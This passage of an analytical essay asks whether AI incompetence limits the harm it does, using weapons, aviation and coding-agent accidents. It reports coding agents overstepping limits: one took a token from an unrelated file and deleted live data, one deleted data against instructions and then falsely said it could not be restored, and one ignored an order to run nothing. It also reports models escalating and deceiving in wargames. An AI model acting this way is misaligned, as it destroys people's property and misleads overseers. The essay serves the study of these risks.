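| Drone that needs approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area, and a person approves each strike | One stray missile, after which the person can refuse further strikes |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | It searches by itself, perhaps for 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

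The software is equally incompetent in every row, but the possible damage varies greatly. This strongly supports the view that deployment context, rather than incompetence itself, determines how much harm a failure does.

Scharre's larger worry was that many copies of a weapon could share one fault, as Cruise's cars did, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1% chance of attacking friendly forces in some unusual situation. If the failures are independent, one weapon will attack on average, and the chance that ten or more attack is less than one in ten million. If all 100 weapons share the same fault, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all of them attack.

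Scharre's analysis has limits. He assumed that the weapons worked well in most conditions and allowed that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. A low enough failure rate could outweigh the greater potential damage, but that rate would be hard to measure in peacetime. His comparison also depends on the person in the loop making a real judgment. He excluded approvals given as a formality, but Hawley's experience suggests that these are common. Hawley wrote that decision makers sometimes consider the requirement for human control met if "a warm body" is at the console, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice.

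### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could also influence a war by advising the people who make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested this in simulated crises by putting language models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 days. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each model played all eight countries in ten runs of each of three scenarios, for 150 runs in total. The models could choose peaceful actions, such as negotiation, or violent ones, up to a nuclear strike.

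All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare, and GPT-4-Base was the most likely to take extreme actions. These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Newer models reasoned much better but were not more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks on the other side's homeland were rare. The models anticipated their opponents' moves and tried to deceive them. None ever chose to give in or withdraw, but they sometimes reduced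 the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is troubling because real crises usually have deadlines.

The 95% figure does not estimate how often such a model would start a nuclear war. Payne's 21 games shared one design, and different options, goals or rules for winning might have produced very different results. The models may have treated the exercise as a game, in which using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences. They also had no generals, allies or voters to restrain them, whereas a real adviser would have to persuade somebody to accept a recommendation.

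Comparing models with people helps to distinguish a model's tendencies from the effects of the game. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a wargame about a fictional clash between the United States and China that 214 national security experts had also played. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. The study compares models with people only in an exercise, so it doesn't show how either would behave in a war.

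### AI and targeting errors

Evidence from real wars is harder to interpret, because armed forces rarely publish what their software recommended. The most detailed allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. They also said that they often spent only about 20 seconds reviewing a name before a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

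If the officers' figures were right and the sample was representative, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. That would be a far larger failure than Patriot's, and human review would have done little to limit it. But the military disputes the central facts, and no public inquiry comparable to the Tornado inquiry has examined the records. Even on the officers' account, commanders chose to accept the error rate and keep the reviews short, so the software would only partly explain the failure.

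A more recent accident has official findings but no established link to AI. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, after mistaking both jets for enemy missiles. The two crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and the near miss to many problems, some of them systemic. The accident closely resembles what happened in 2003, but the ship's highly computerised combat system is not enough reason to call it an AI targeting error.

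To blame AI for a mistaken strike, investigators would need to know what data the software had, what it recommended, and whether the people involved would have chosen differently without it. A program that selects a building from an outdated map may be making the same mistake a human analyst would have made. The information needed to judge this can take years to emerge, if it ever does. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down, according to a newspaper article in the AI Incident Database, and the Defense Science Board published only a summary of its findings. Such delays also mean that faults take longer to fix, since other forces that use the same equipment may not learn what went wrong.

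## Whether these accidents were failures of capability

An accident counts against the claim that AI incompetence limits itself only if the system lacked the skill or knowledge to do what its designers intended. If it skilfully pursued some other goal, the accident is an example of what alignment researchers already consider the greater danger. Accident investigators rarely need to make this distinction, because they are trying to prevent the next accident. AI researchers have proposed three tests for making it, which sometimes give conflicting results.

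### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues compare two ways of predicting what a system does. An *agent* model assumes that the system acts to score well on some reward function R. A *device* model assumes that it follows some rule d with no aim behind it. Let τ stand for everything the system did and encountered in one run, let η_agt(R) be how plausible each reward was beforehand, and let η_dev(d) be the same for each rule. The two kinds of model then give the run these probabilities:

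p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system scores badly on the intended reward in the new situation and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The second condition means that the system's behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of a goal than as the output of a rule. The most likely goals are those with the highest p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

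Suppose a system makes ten moves through a maze, each in one of four directions, and reaches the far corner by a winding route. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible lists of ten moves. If every fixed list is equally plausible as a device, p_dev is about one in a million. Suppose also that an agent heading for the corner would make each correct move 90% of the time, and that this goal had a prior plausibility of 1%. Then p_agt is at least 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, which is more than 3,600 times p_dev.

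If the route had been a straight line, though, the rule "always go right" would have fitted it perfectly. If that rule has a starting plausibility of 1%, p_dev is at least 0.01, and the device model fits better. So the answer can depend on the starting plausibilities, and researchers have no agreed way to set them for a language model or an aircraft. Langosco and colleagues did the calculation for a small grid world. They also suggest basing the agent model on agents trained for each candidate reward, but note that this is intractable in practice.

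A system that fits the device model better did not fail through goal misgeneralization, but it was not necessarily incompetent. For example, the mutual fund's selling program in the Flash Crash was plainly a device, and it did exactly what its user had asked.

### Quick tuning

A system can also act purposefully and still be unable to do what its designers wanted. In their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues therefore added the condition that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system was capable of the intended task in the new situation. Otherwise, they call it a capability failure. They provisionally define a system as capable if people could tune it to do the task well in much less time than training it from scratch would take. Tuning might mean rewording the instructions or giving the model a little further training.

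One experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that a failure can look like stupidity even when the model is capable of the task. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, but when there were none, it still tended to ask a question first. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer once the user had replied. The model could do the arithmetic, and the researchers conclude that it had learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

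The test's weak point is the word "quickly". In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer remained. As it got better at chopping, it stripped most copies of its world bare, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization, but since the agent took so long to learn restraint, one could equally say that it lacked the skill of managing a forest.

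### Whether the system knew

A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), classifies a failure as misalignment if the system knew that its action would cause harm its developer did not intend, and as a mistake otherwise. It attributes mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

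"Knew" has a broad meaning here. Under the paper's definition, a harmful output is misaligned if it occurred for an *intrinsic reason* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system does not have to be able to state this factor, but researchers might find it with a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the harm has an extrinsic reason, and the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

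Under this definition, a program that rejects loan applicants from a minority group because of a bias in its training counts as misaligned, although many people would just call it badly made. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. It uses them to choose countermeasures, and on that basis it sets mistakes aside as a lower priority. In principle, people can discover misalignment by examining the model alone, but to rule out mistakes they must also examine the deployment context.

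### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

All three tests face an old difficulty. A system's behaviour depends on both its goal and its skill, but an observer sees only the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann wrote this as π = p(R), where π is the behaviour, R is the reward and p is the "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour. Many pairs of p and R give the same π. The same behaviour could come from a perfect planner with a reward for doing exactly what the system did, a planner that always does the worst possible thing and has the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards and has any reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest pair does not solve the problem, because these absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one.

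Commenters on *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik's 2019 note on capability and alignment, ran into the same difficulty. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of objective. Someone suggested an image classifier that misclassifies a picture of a panda. The first commenter asked why that was not a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. In another comment, someone partly agreed, because training rewards a classifier for using fragile cues that work on ordinary pictures.

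The same comment gave a cleaner example, a robot that plans by searching through possible movements. In a new place the search may be too hard, so the robot scores badly on the reward its designers gave it. But an observer who assumed the robot planned perfectly would infer a different reward from its behaviour and call the failure misdirected. The first reader then asked why anyone should separate capability from alignment if behaviour cannot be split into the two.

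The reply was that extra information, which people often have, can distinguish incompetence from different goals. People can usually tell which of the two explains a colleague's failure, and researchers can experiment with a model by changing its prompt or training it further. This reply is convincing for the accidents with good records. A car that drives into a pedestrian at nearly full speed could be bad at predicting people's paths or indifferent to people. In the Tempe crash, the log of changing classifications showed that the software kept losing track of where the woman was going.

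Another commenter proposed measuring retained skill directly. Researchers would infer a reward from the system's behaviour in the new situation, train a second system until it did equally well on that reward, and count the training steps. A higher count would mean that the first system had kept more skill. This method has the advantage of relying less on human judgement, but it still requires inferring a reward from behaviour, which was the original problem.

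### nostalgebraist's question

In July 2020 a writer known as nostalgebraist asked whether the misdirected learning described in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper Mikulik co-wrote, was really anything new. The paper warns that training might produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The model is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may skilfully head for the red objects.

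To nostalgebraist, this was a textbook failure to generalize. A simple classifier trained only on red doors would make the same error without any internal search. It would also apply what it had learned perfectly well to the new pictures, so its "capabilities" would have generalized too. By that standard, almost any failure of a trained system could count as competent pursuit of the wrong thing, and few pure capability failures would remain.

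A co-author of the paper agreed that pseudo-alignment was a kind of robustness problem, but argued that it was a narrow kind that deserved special concern. Another respondent put less weight on mesa-optimizers, and argued that researchers had long known that capabilities could generalize while objectives did not, but had paid the possibility little attention. This respondent conceded that the line between the two failures is blurry, and warned that a roughly aligned system might do very bad things undetected even in familiar situations, in which case "failure to generalize" would be the wrong description.

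A third reply matters most for the self-limiting claim. Its author suggested that misdirected systems stand out because they reliably steer the world in some direction, whereas ordinary generalization failures "usually do not have such an impact", but recognized that this comes awkwardly close to defining the category by how much damage it does. If researchers reserve the word "misdirected" for failures with large effects, incompetence becomes harmless by definition and no accident could show otherwise. The self-limiting claim is worth testing only if people classify failures by their causes before looking at the damage.

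### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, more than any other accident considered here, so it matters whether they were failures of capability. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

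On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air jet leaving Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power to the tail's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not move the tail by hand at such high speed. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

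The agent-and-device comparison favors treating MCAS as a device, because a short rule predicts every one of those movements, including the five-second pauses. From the cockpit, though, this must have looked like a struggle against an opponent. A system trying to get the nose down against the pilots' wishes would have had no reason to pause, and might have tried something else when they resisted. MCAS repeated the same movement, and when a crew cut the power, it did nothing to restore it. Another crew had cut the power on the Lion Air jet's previous flight and landed safely.

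The knowledge test also points to a mistake. MCAS relied on a false reading from one sensor and did not use the working sensor on the other side of the aircraft. Boeing, however, had some warning. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, while the company's safety analysis assumed that crews would react in about four seconds. If designers' decisions counted as part of a "training process", Boeing's knowledge might make MCAS misaligned, but the same reasoning would apply to any system with a design flaw that an engineer had noticed.

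The tuning test works badly here because it is about skills that a trained model already has and fails to use. MCAS had no hidden ability to recognise a false reading. Boeing's eventual repair added one by making MCAS compare both sensors, and also limited it to one push for each high reading. This was a small change to the logic, but that doesn't show that the original was already capable of the intended task.

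The 737 MAX was a clear capability failure, because MCAS could not detect that the reading it relied on was false. The software worked as specified, which might suggest that its objective was at fault, but Boeing's purpose was to stop the nose from rising too high, and MCAS served that purpose as well as it could with a false reading. The case is therefore a serious counterexample to the self-limiting claim. The pilots noticed the failure within seconds and still could not stop it. After the first crash, American regulators estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying until three days after the second crash.

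### Coding agents that deleted live data

A modern coding agent's failures are harder to classify than those of a device of this kind, because the agent reads files, writes commands and changes its plan when something doesn't work. The best documented of these failures is the nine-second deletion that Mallett described. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, it happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

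PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that some credentials did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send one command, and Railway's system deleted the live database along with the backups stored in the same volume.

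In their own accounts, both companies say the agent used a Railway token. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a later retelling, describes an AWS key, but the companies' accounts are better evidence. The companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens were available, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Each company had a reason to stress the other's part in the accident, but neither disputes that the token could delete live data or that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

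When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also wrote that it had broken a rule, which it quoted, against running destructive commands without a request from the user. This text, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. The rule is easier to verify, and Crane says it is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project.

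The agent-and-device comparison clearly favours an agent. Searching unrelated files for a token and then writing a working command with it makes sense as an attempt to clear an obstacle, and no simple rule would predict it. The tuning test would require researchers to recreate the situation, run the model many times and see whether a small change to its instructions stopped the deletions. The same model usually completes such tasks without destroying anything, which suggests it was capable of this one. But the most obvious small change, a written rule against destructive commands, was already in place and did not prevent the deletion.

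The knowledge test has two results because the agent went wrong in two ways. If its explanation is accurate, it did not know that the volume held live data, and that part was a mistake. But it also broke the rule about destructive commands, which was in its instructions, and used a token that no one had given it for this purpose.

The agent was probably both incompetent and misdirected, and the harm required both faults. If the agent had guessed correctly, it would have deleted a test volume without permission, and Crane might never have noticed. If it had been just as confused but had asked before deleting anything, he could have told it that the volume was live. The harm also required some skill, because a weaker agent might not have found the token or known how to use it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can cause trouble without malice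 by pursuing a legitimate goal in a way nobody anticipated.

The damage was smaller than it first appeared. Crane's customers spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings had vanished, and he at first restored the system from a three-month-old copy. Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed this. Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. The safeguards that limited the loss were part of the deployment context and would have worked as well whether the agent was confused or disobedient.

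Other deletions fall at different points between the two. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database in July 2026 after confusing the live environment with the test one. Backups saved only part of the data. If the model had permission to delete the test database, this was only a mistake, and a clearer example of incompetence than the PocketOS case.

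The Replit agent's deletion of a database in July 2025 looks more like disobedience than a failure of capability, because it went against explicit instructions. The agent afterwards told the database's owner, the investor Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he tried and it worked. A false statement like that delays repair whether the model was deceiving him or was wrong about the software, and no one can tell which from the conversation alone.

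Sometimes the tool around the model is at fault too. In a December 2025 case that Crane recounts, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the mode meant to enforce such limits. The bug explains why Cursor didn't block the commands, but not why the model issued them.

The size of a loss doesn't show whether a failure of capability caused it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's work at more than 450 files a second, by the figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Another agent reportedly wiped a television show's finished season from a production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. An agent could cause either loss by mistyping a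 location or by deciding to free up space.

### Which accidents remain

Applying the same tests to the earlier accidents leaves most of them as capability failures, though not all:

| Accident | What the system did | Capability failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Acted on a false sensor reading | Clearly |
| Therac-25 | Missed an operator's correction; skipped a safety check | Clearly |
| Knight Capital | Kept trading because it no longer counted completed orders | Clearly |
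| AWS outage | Installed an outdated list of addresses, then deleted it | Clearly |
| Patriot shootdowns | Classified a jet, and then radar interference, as missiles | Clearly, though people's decisions contributed |
| Cruise dragging | Located the impact on the wrong side of the car | Clearly |
| Tempe crash | Failed to predict a pedestrian's path; delayed braking by design | Mostly |
| Epic sepsis model | May have learned to recognise doctors' suspicions | Doubtful |
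| PocketOS deletion | Misjudged what it was deleting; acted without permission | Partly |
| Flash Crash | Sold at the pace its user had set | No |

The Epic model is the least clear case. Its poor results at Michigan look like incompetence, but if it had learned from Epic's records to recognise doctors' suspicions, it may have been fairly good at a task nobody intended. Under DeepMind's broad definition, that would be misalignment, because the error would have come from the training data. The poor results may also have had simpler causes, such as differences between hospitals.

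Nearly all the deaths in the table come from accidents in the rows marked "clearly", so the objection to the self-limiting claim does not depend on the disputed cases. A defender of the claim can reply that those rows contain mostly conventional software, which alignment researchers never had in mind. That is a fair point about the evidence, though none of the four reasons for expecting incompetence to stay harmless depends on how a system acquired its behaviour. The clearest cases do involve the simplest systems. An agent that can look for its own tools can, within nine seconds, act on both a false picture of the world and a mistaken view of what it is allowed to do, whereas a program like MCAS can make only the first kind of error.

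## The reply that harm from incompetence is bounded by what the system controls

People who consider a wrong goal the greater danger can accept that incompetent systems kill people, that a fault may go unnoticed for months, and that somebody may step in too late. They reply that an incompetent system can destroy only what people have put under its control, whereas a capable system with a wrong goal might take control of more. These accidents are evidence about the first kind of system.

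### Delegated power and nuclear contamination

Paul Christiano's distinction between "benign" and "malign" failures already included this idea. He thought a benign failure could threaten human survival only in situations where survival was already at stake. He compared such failures to physical or computer security weaknesses, which make a disaster possible without pushing events towards one. He thought a malign failure could threaten humanity even without any other dangerous technology.

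*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is mainly about AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and seek it because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith wrote that systems that don't seek power may also do a lot of harm, but that this harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have". Such systems also won't try to keep that power when people move to stop them. He therefore found it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

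Carlsmith described the harm from a plane crash or a bridge collapse as "limited, contained, and passive". He also used nuclear contamination as a comparison. It is hard to clean up or stop from spreading, but it does not try to spread and cannot outthink the people containing it.

Carlsmith's argument differs from the claim that incompetence limits itself because it is mostly about exposure, which that claim leaves out. His argument can hold even if accidents are large, as long as the harm stays below a limit set by *delegated power*, the power that operators gave the system. He wants to rule out the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and no car or airliner accident comes close to that.

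Carlsmith also likened a power-seeking AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads, and this comparison complicates the argument. A virus has no plans, as he acknowledged, but it can infect millions of people by copying itself, without anyone giving it that power. The Morris worm also spread by copying itself in 1988, using a badly chosen copying rule. So the harm from a system without goals stays within the power that people delegated only if the system also cannot spread.

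### Why Google DeepMind sets mistakes aside

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues similarly consider it fairly implausible that a mistake alone could cause severe harm, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan. They argue that when a system makes a mistake, no adversary is looking for a way around the precautions, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well as it does for human mistakes. Where people already expect attackers, defences that can withstand a deliberate attack should also withstand an accident.

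They use "severe harm" to mean an incident that significantly harms humanity, which they acknowledge is a very high bar. The 737 MAX crashes would not meet it, so their conclusion could be true even if AI mistakes killed thousands of people.

They recommend four precautions:

- **Make systems more capable**, since mistakes come from a lack of skill or information.
- **Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes.** American and Chinese leaders, for example, have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
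- **Use a shield**, a separate check that an action is safe before the system carries it out. An AI system that cooled data centres had one to keep conditions within safe limits.
- **Deploy in stages**, and raise the stakes only after fixing the problems that appear at each stage, as developers of self-driving cars do.

The accidents support shields most clearly. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept a potentially lethal software fault from causing harm, and an enforced position limit would have stopped Knight Capital's runaway orders almost at once. Staged deployment is less dependable against rare faults like Cruise's, which millions of miles of driving had not revealed.

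More capability helps only if the system also has the information it needs. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often share important facts in conversation, so a system that reads only digital records may lack them however capable it is. An agent that splits a large job into many smaller ones can also fail to track the constraints on the whole job. The researchers expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow significantly as AI systems take more actions themselves.

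The point about defences against attackers is weaker for mistakes made by a system that already has access. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with a valid token, so a defence that checked only the token would have allowed the deletion. But the same plan recommends treating models that might be misaligned as untrusted insiders, with limited access and close monitoring. Those measures would also catch many honest mistakes.

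### Mistakes that leave the system's control

Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could still cause severe harm. In the military, competition may push commanders to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. In research, an AI scientist might invent something dangerous without realising it, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already warned about mirror life, but a future invention might come without a warning.

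The research case is a serious problem for the bounding argument. An AI scientist might be allowed only to write reports, and the harm would come from people who trusted those reports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the historical example of chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and fire extinguishers without knowing they would damage the ozone layer. Millions of buyers together exposed the whole planet to them, though no single buyer did. If exposure includes everything people might do with a system's output, it can be the whole world, and then the bound offers little reassurance.

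A defender can answer that people were still able to correct the error. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, and the chemicals could not interfere. According to Grey and Segerie, the phase-out required a clear scientific consensus and available substitutes. A faster-acting invention might not leave time for either.

A mistake can also create a system with a wrong goal. Grey and Segerie recount that OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a version of its language model GPT-2. The model kept writing fluent English but made it as offensive as possible, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only when training had finished. Christiano described a similar possibility, in which a system guesses people's preferences slightly wrong, searches for the best way to satisfy its guess, and so works skillfully against what they want.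 In such cases, the harm from incompetence would be limited only if the harm from the resulting wrong goal were limited.

### The reply and the accidents

In most of the accidents already described, though, the harm came directly from what the system controlled:

| Accident | Exposure | Time to stop | What ended the failure | Did the system resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | People near each car | 9 seconds for the car; 24 days for the fleet | A wheel fault; then a regulator and the company | No, though the company was slow to disclose the dragging |
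| Boeing 737 MAX | Everyone on board each aircraft | Too late on both flights; four and a half months for the fleet | The crashes; then regulators | It repeated one command but never changed tactics |
| Knight Capital | The firm's capital | 45 minutes | Staff, after a failed repair | No |
| AWS outage | Businesses that relied on the affected region | 14.5 hours | Engineers | No, but automatic retries slowed the repair |
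| Therac-25 | One patient at a time on each of 11 machines | 20 months | Regulators, after a physicist reproduced a fault | No |
| Patriot shootdowns | Aircraft within range | Too late both times; 11 days for the force | New limits on firing | No |
| 1979 false warning | Possibly a nuclear war | 8 minutes | Officers who compared sensors | No |
| PocketOS deletion | One company's data | Too late; over in 9 seconds | The deletion finished; the host later recovered the data | No |

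The last column supports the reply, even for MCAS, which came closest to resisting. Delays were caused by people who misunderstood the fault, companies that protected their reputations, and other automatic processes that interfered.

The exposure column supports the reply less than it seems to. Harm never exceeded exposure in any row because exposure is defined as the most that can be lost. The reply is informative only if operators choose that limit, or at least know it in advance. Knight had not enforced its position limit, and the PocketOS token allowed far more than its purpose required. Each system could do far more damage than its operators had meant to allow, though neither had sought more power in general.

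A more accurate version of the reply is that an incompetent system can do only as much harm as people's actual arrangements permit. Those arrangements can give it far more power than people intended, and operators often discover this during the accident.

### A limit as high as a nuclear war

The most obvious objection to the reply is that bounded harm can still be catastrophic. If a government connected an unreliable program to its nuclear missiles, the program could start a nuclear war without gaining any power for itself. Christiano's concession about high-stakes situations already covers this case.

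Defenders can answer that such situations are rare and easy to identify. In most jobs, a few careless actions cannot kill millions of people, so governments could ban AI from the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues suggest. This answer is good as far as it goes, because it traces the danger to the decision to deploy AI, which people can change without first solving any problem in AI research.

But people have used fallible systems where the stakes were extreme before, including the warning computers of 1979, although no machine could have launched the missiles. Carlsmith himself wrote that the human safety record at nuclear weapons facilities, nuclear power plants and the most secure biological laboratories seems "very far from comforting". He was arguing that people may fail to contain a power-seeking AI, but the record is also evidence of how well people contain mistakes.

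### Pressure to raise the limit

Even if the limit on harm is low at first, it may rise. Carlsmith argued that releasing a risky system can be sensible for one company but bad for everybody, because the company gets the profit while others bear much of the risk. He compared this to carbon emissions. His subject was power-seeking AI, but a company that sells an error-prone system has the same incentive. Grey and Segerie cite algorithmic trading, which they say spread widely before markets had adequate circuit breakers and so contributed to flash crashes.

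Armed forces openly acknowledge this pressure. In a January 2026 memo, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department calls for AI agents that support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike. It also requires arrangements for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. The memo does not mention nuclear weapons, and an order to move quickly is not evidence of an accident. Still, the US government is choosing greater exposure in one of the two settings that Shah and colleagues singled out.

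Outside the military, some forces work against deploying unreliable systems. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute (unrelated to Knight Capital), predicts that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. It cites self-driving cars, where Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise lost its permits, while Waymo, which had a more cautious reputation, became the leader. Carlsmith made the related point that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes.

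This reply is strong where customers and regulators can see who caused the harm, but weaker where they can't. The essay contrasts transport with social media, where researchers still dispute how much damage recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. Punishment can also come late. According to Carlsmith, the direct costs of the 737 MAX crashes were an estimated $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss had not made Boeing fix MCAS in time. The essay leaves military AI out of its analysis.

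### When reliability raises the stakes

Operators may give a system more power just because it has worked well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every action to watching for trouble. Watching can be good supervision, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

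In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) concluded from this pattern that if an AI system is certain to fail at some point, and safety measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful, then those measures make that failure worse. By "failure" they meant an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They compared the system to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her grip the rock, so she falls from higher up and gets hurt more badly.

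Making a system safer can increase the expected loss if its owner then puts more at risk. Suppose a trading program fails once a year and loses $1 million each time, while a better version fails once in ten years. If the owner puts $5 million at risk with the better version, the expected loss falls from $1 million a year to $500,000, although the largest possible loss is five times as high. If the owner puts $20 million at risk, the expected loss rises to $2 million a year. Making the program ten times as reliable therefore reduces the expected loss only if the amount at risk grows less than tenfold.

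Cappelen and colleagues considered the reply that people could limit the damage instead, as a net would for the climber. They doubted that this would work, partly because any safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. That worry is more serious for a system that searches for gaps in its safeguards. For the trading program, a fixed cap on losses would stop exposure from rising with reliability, even if the owner's confidence kept growing. The argument is therefore a better reason to cap exposure than to stop making systems reliable.

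### Reach that nobody has measured

Operators can cap the harm a system does only if they know what to restrict. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions that agents took through its public service. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring, though 0.8% is about 8,000 actions.

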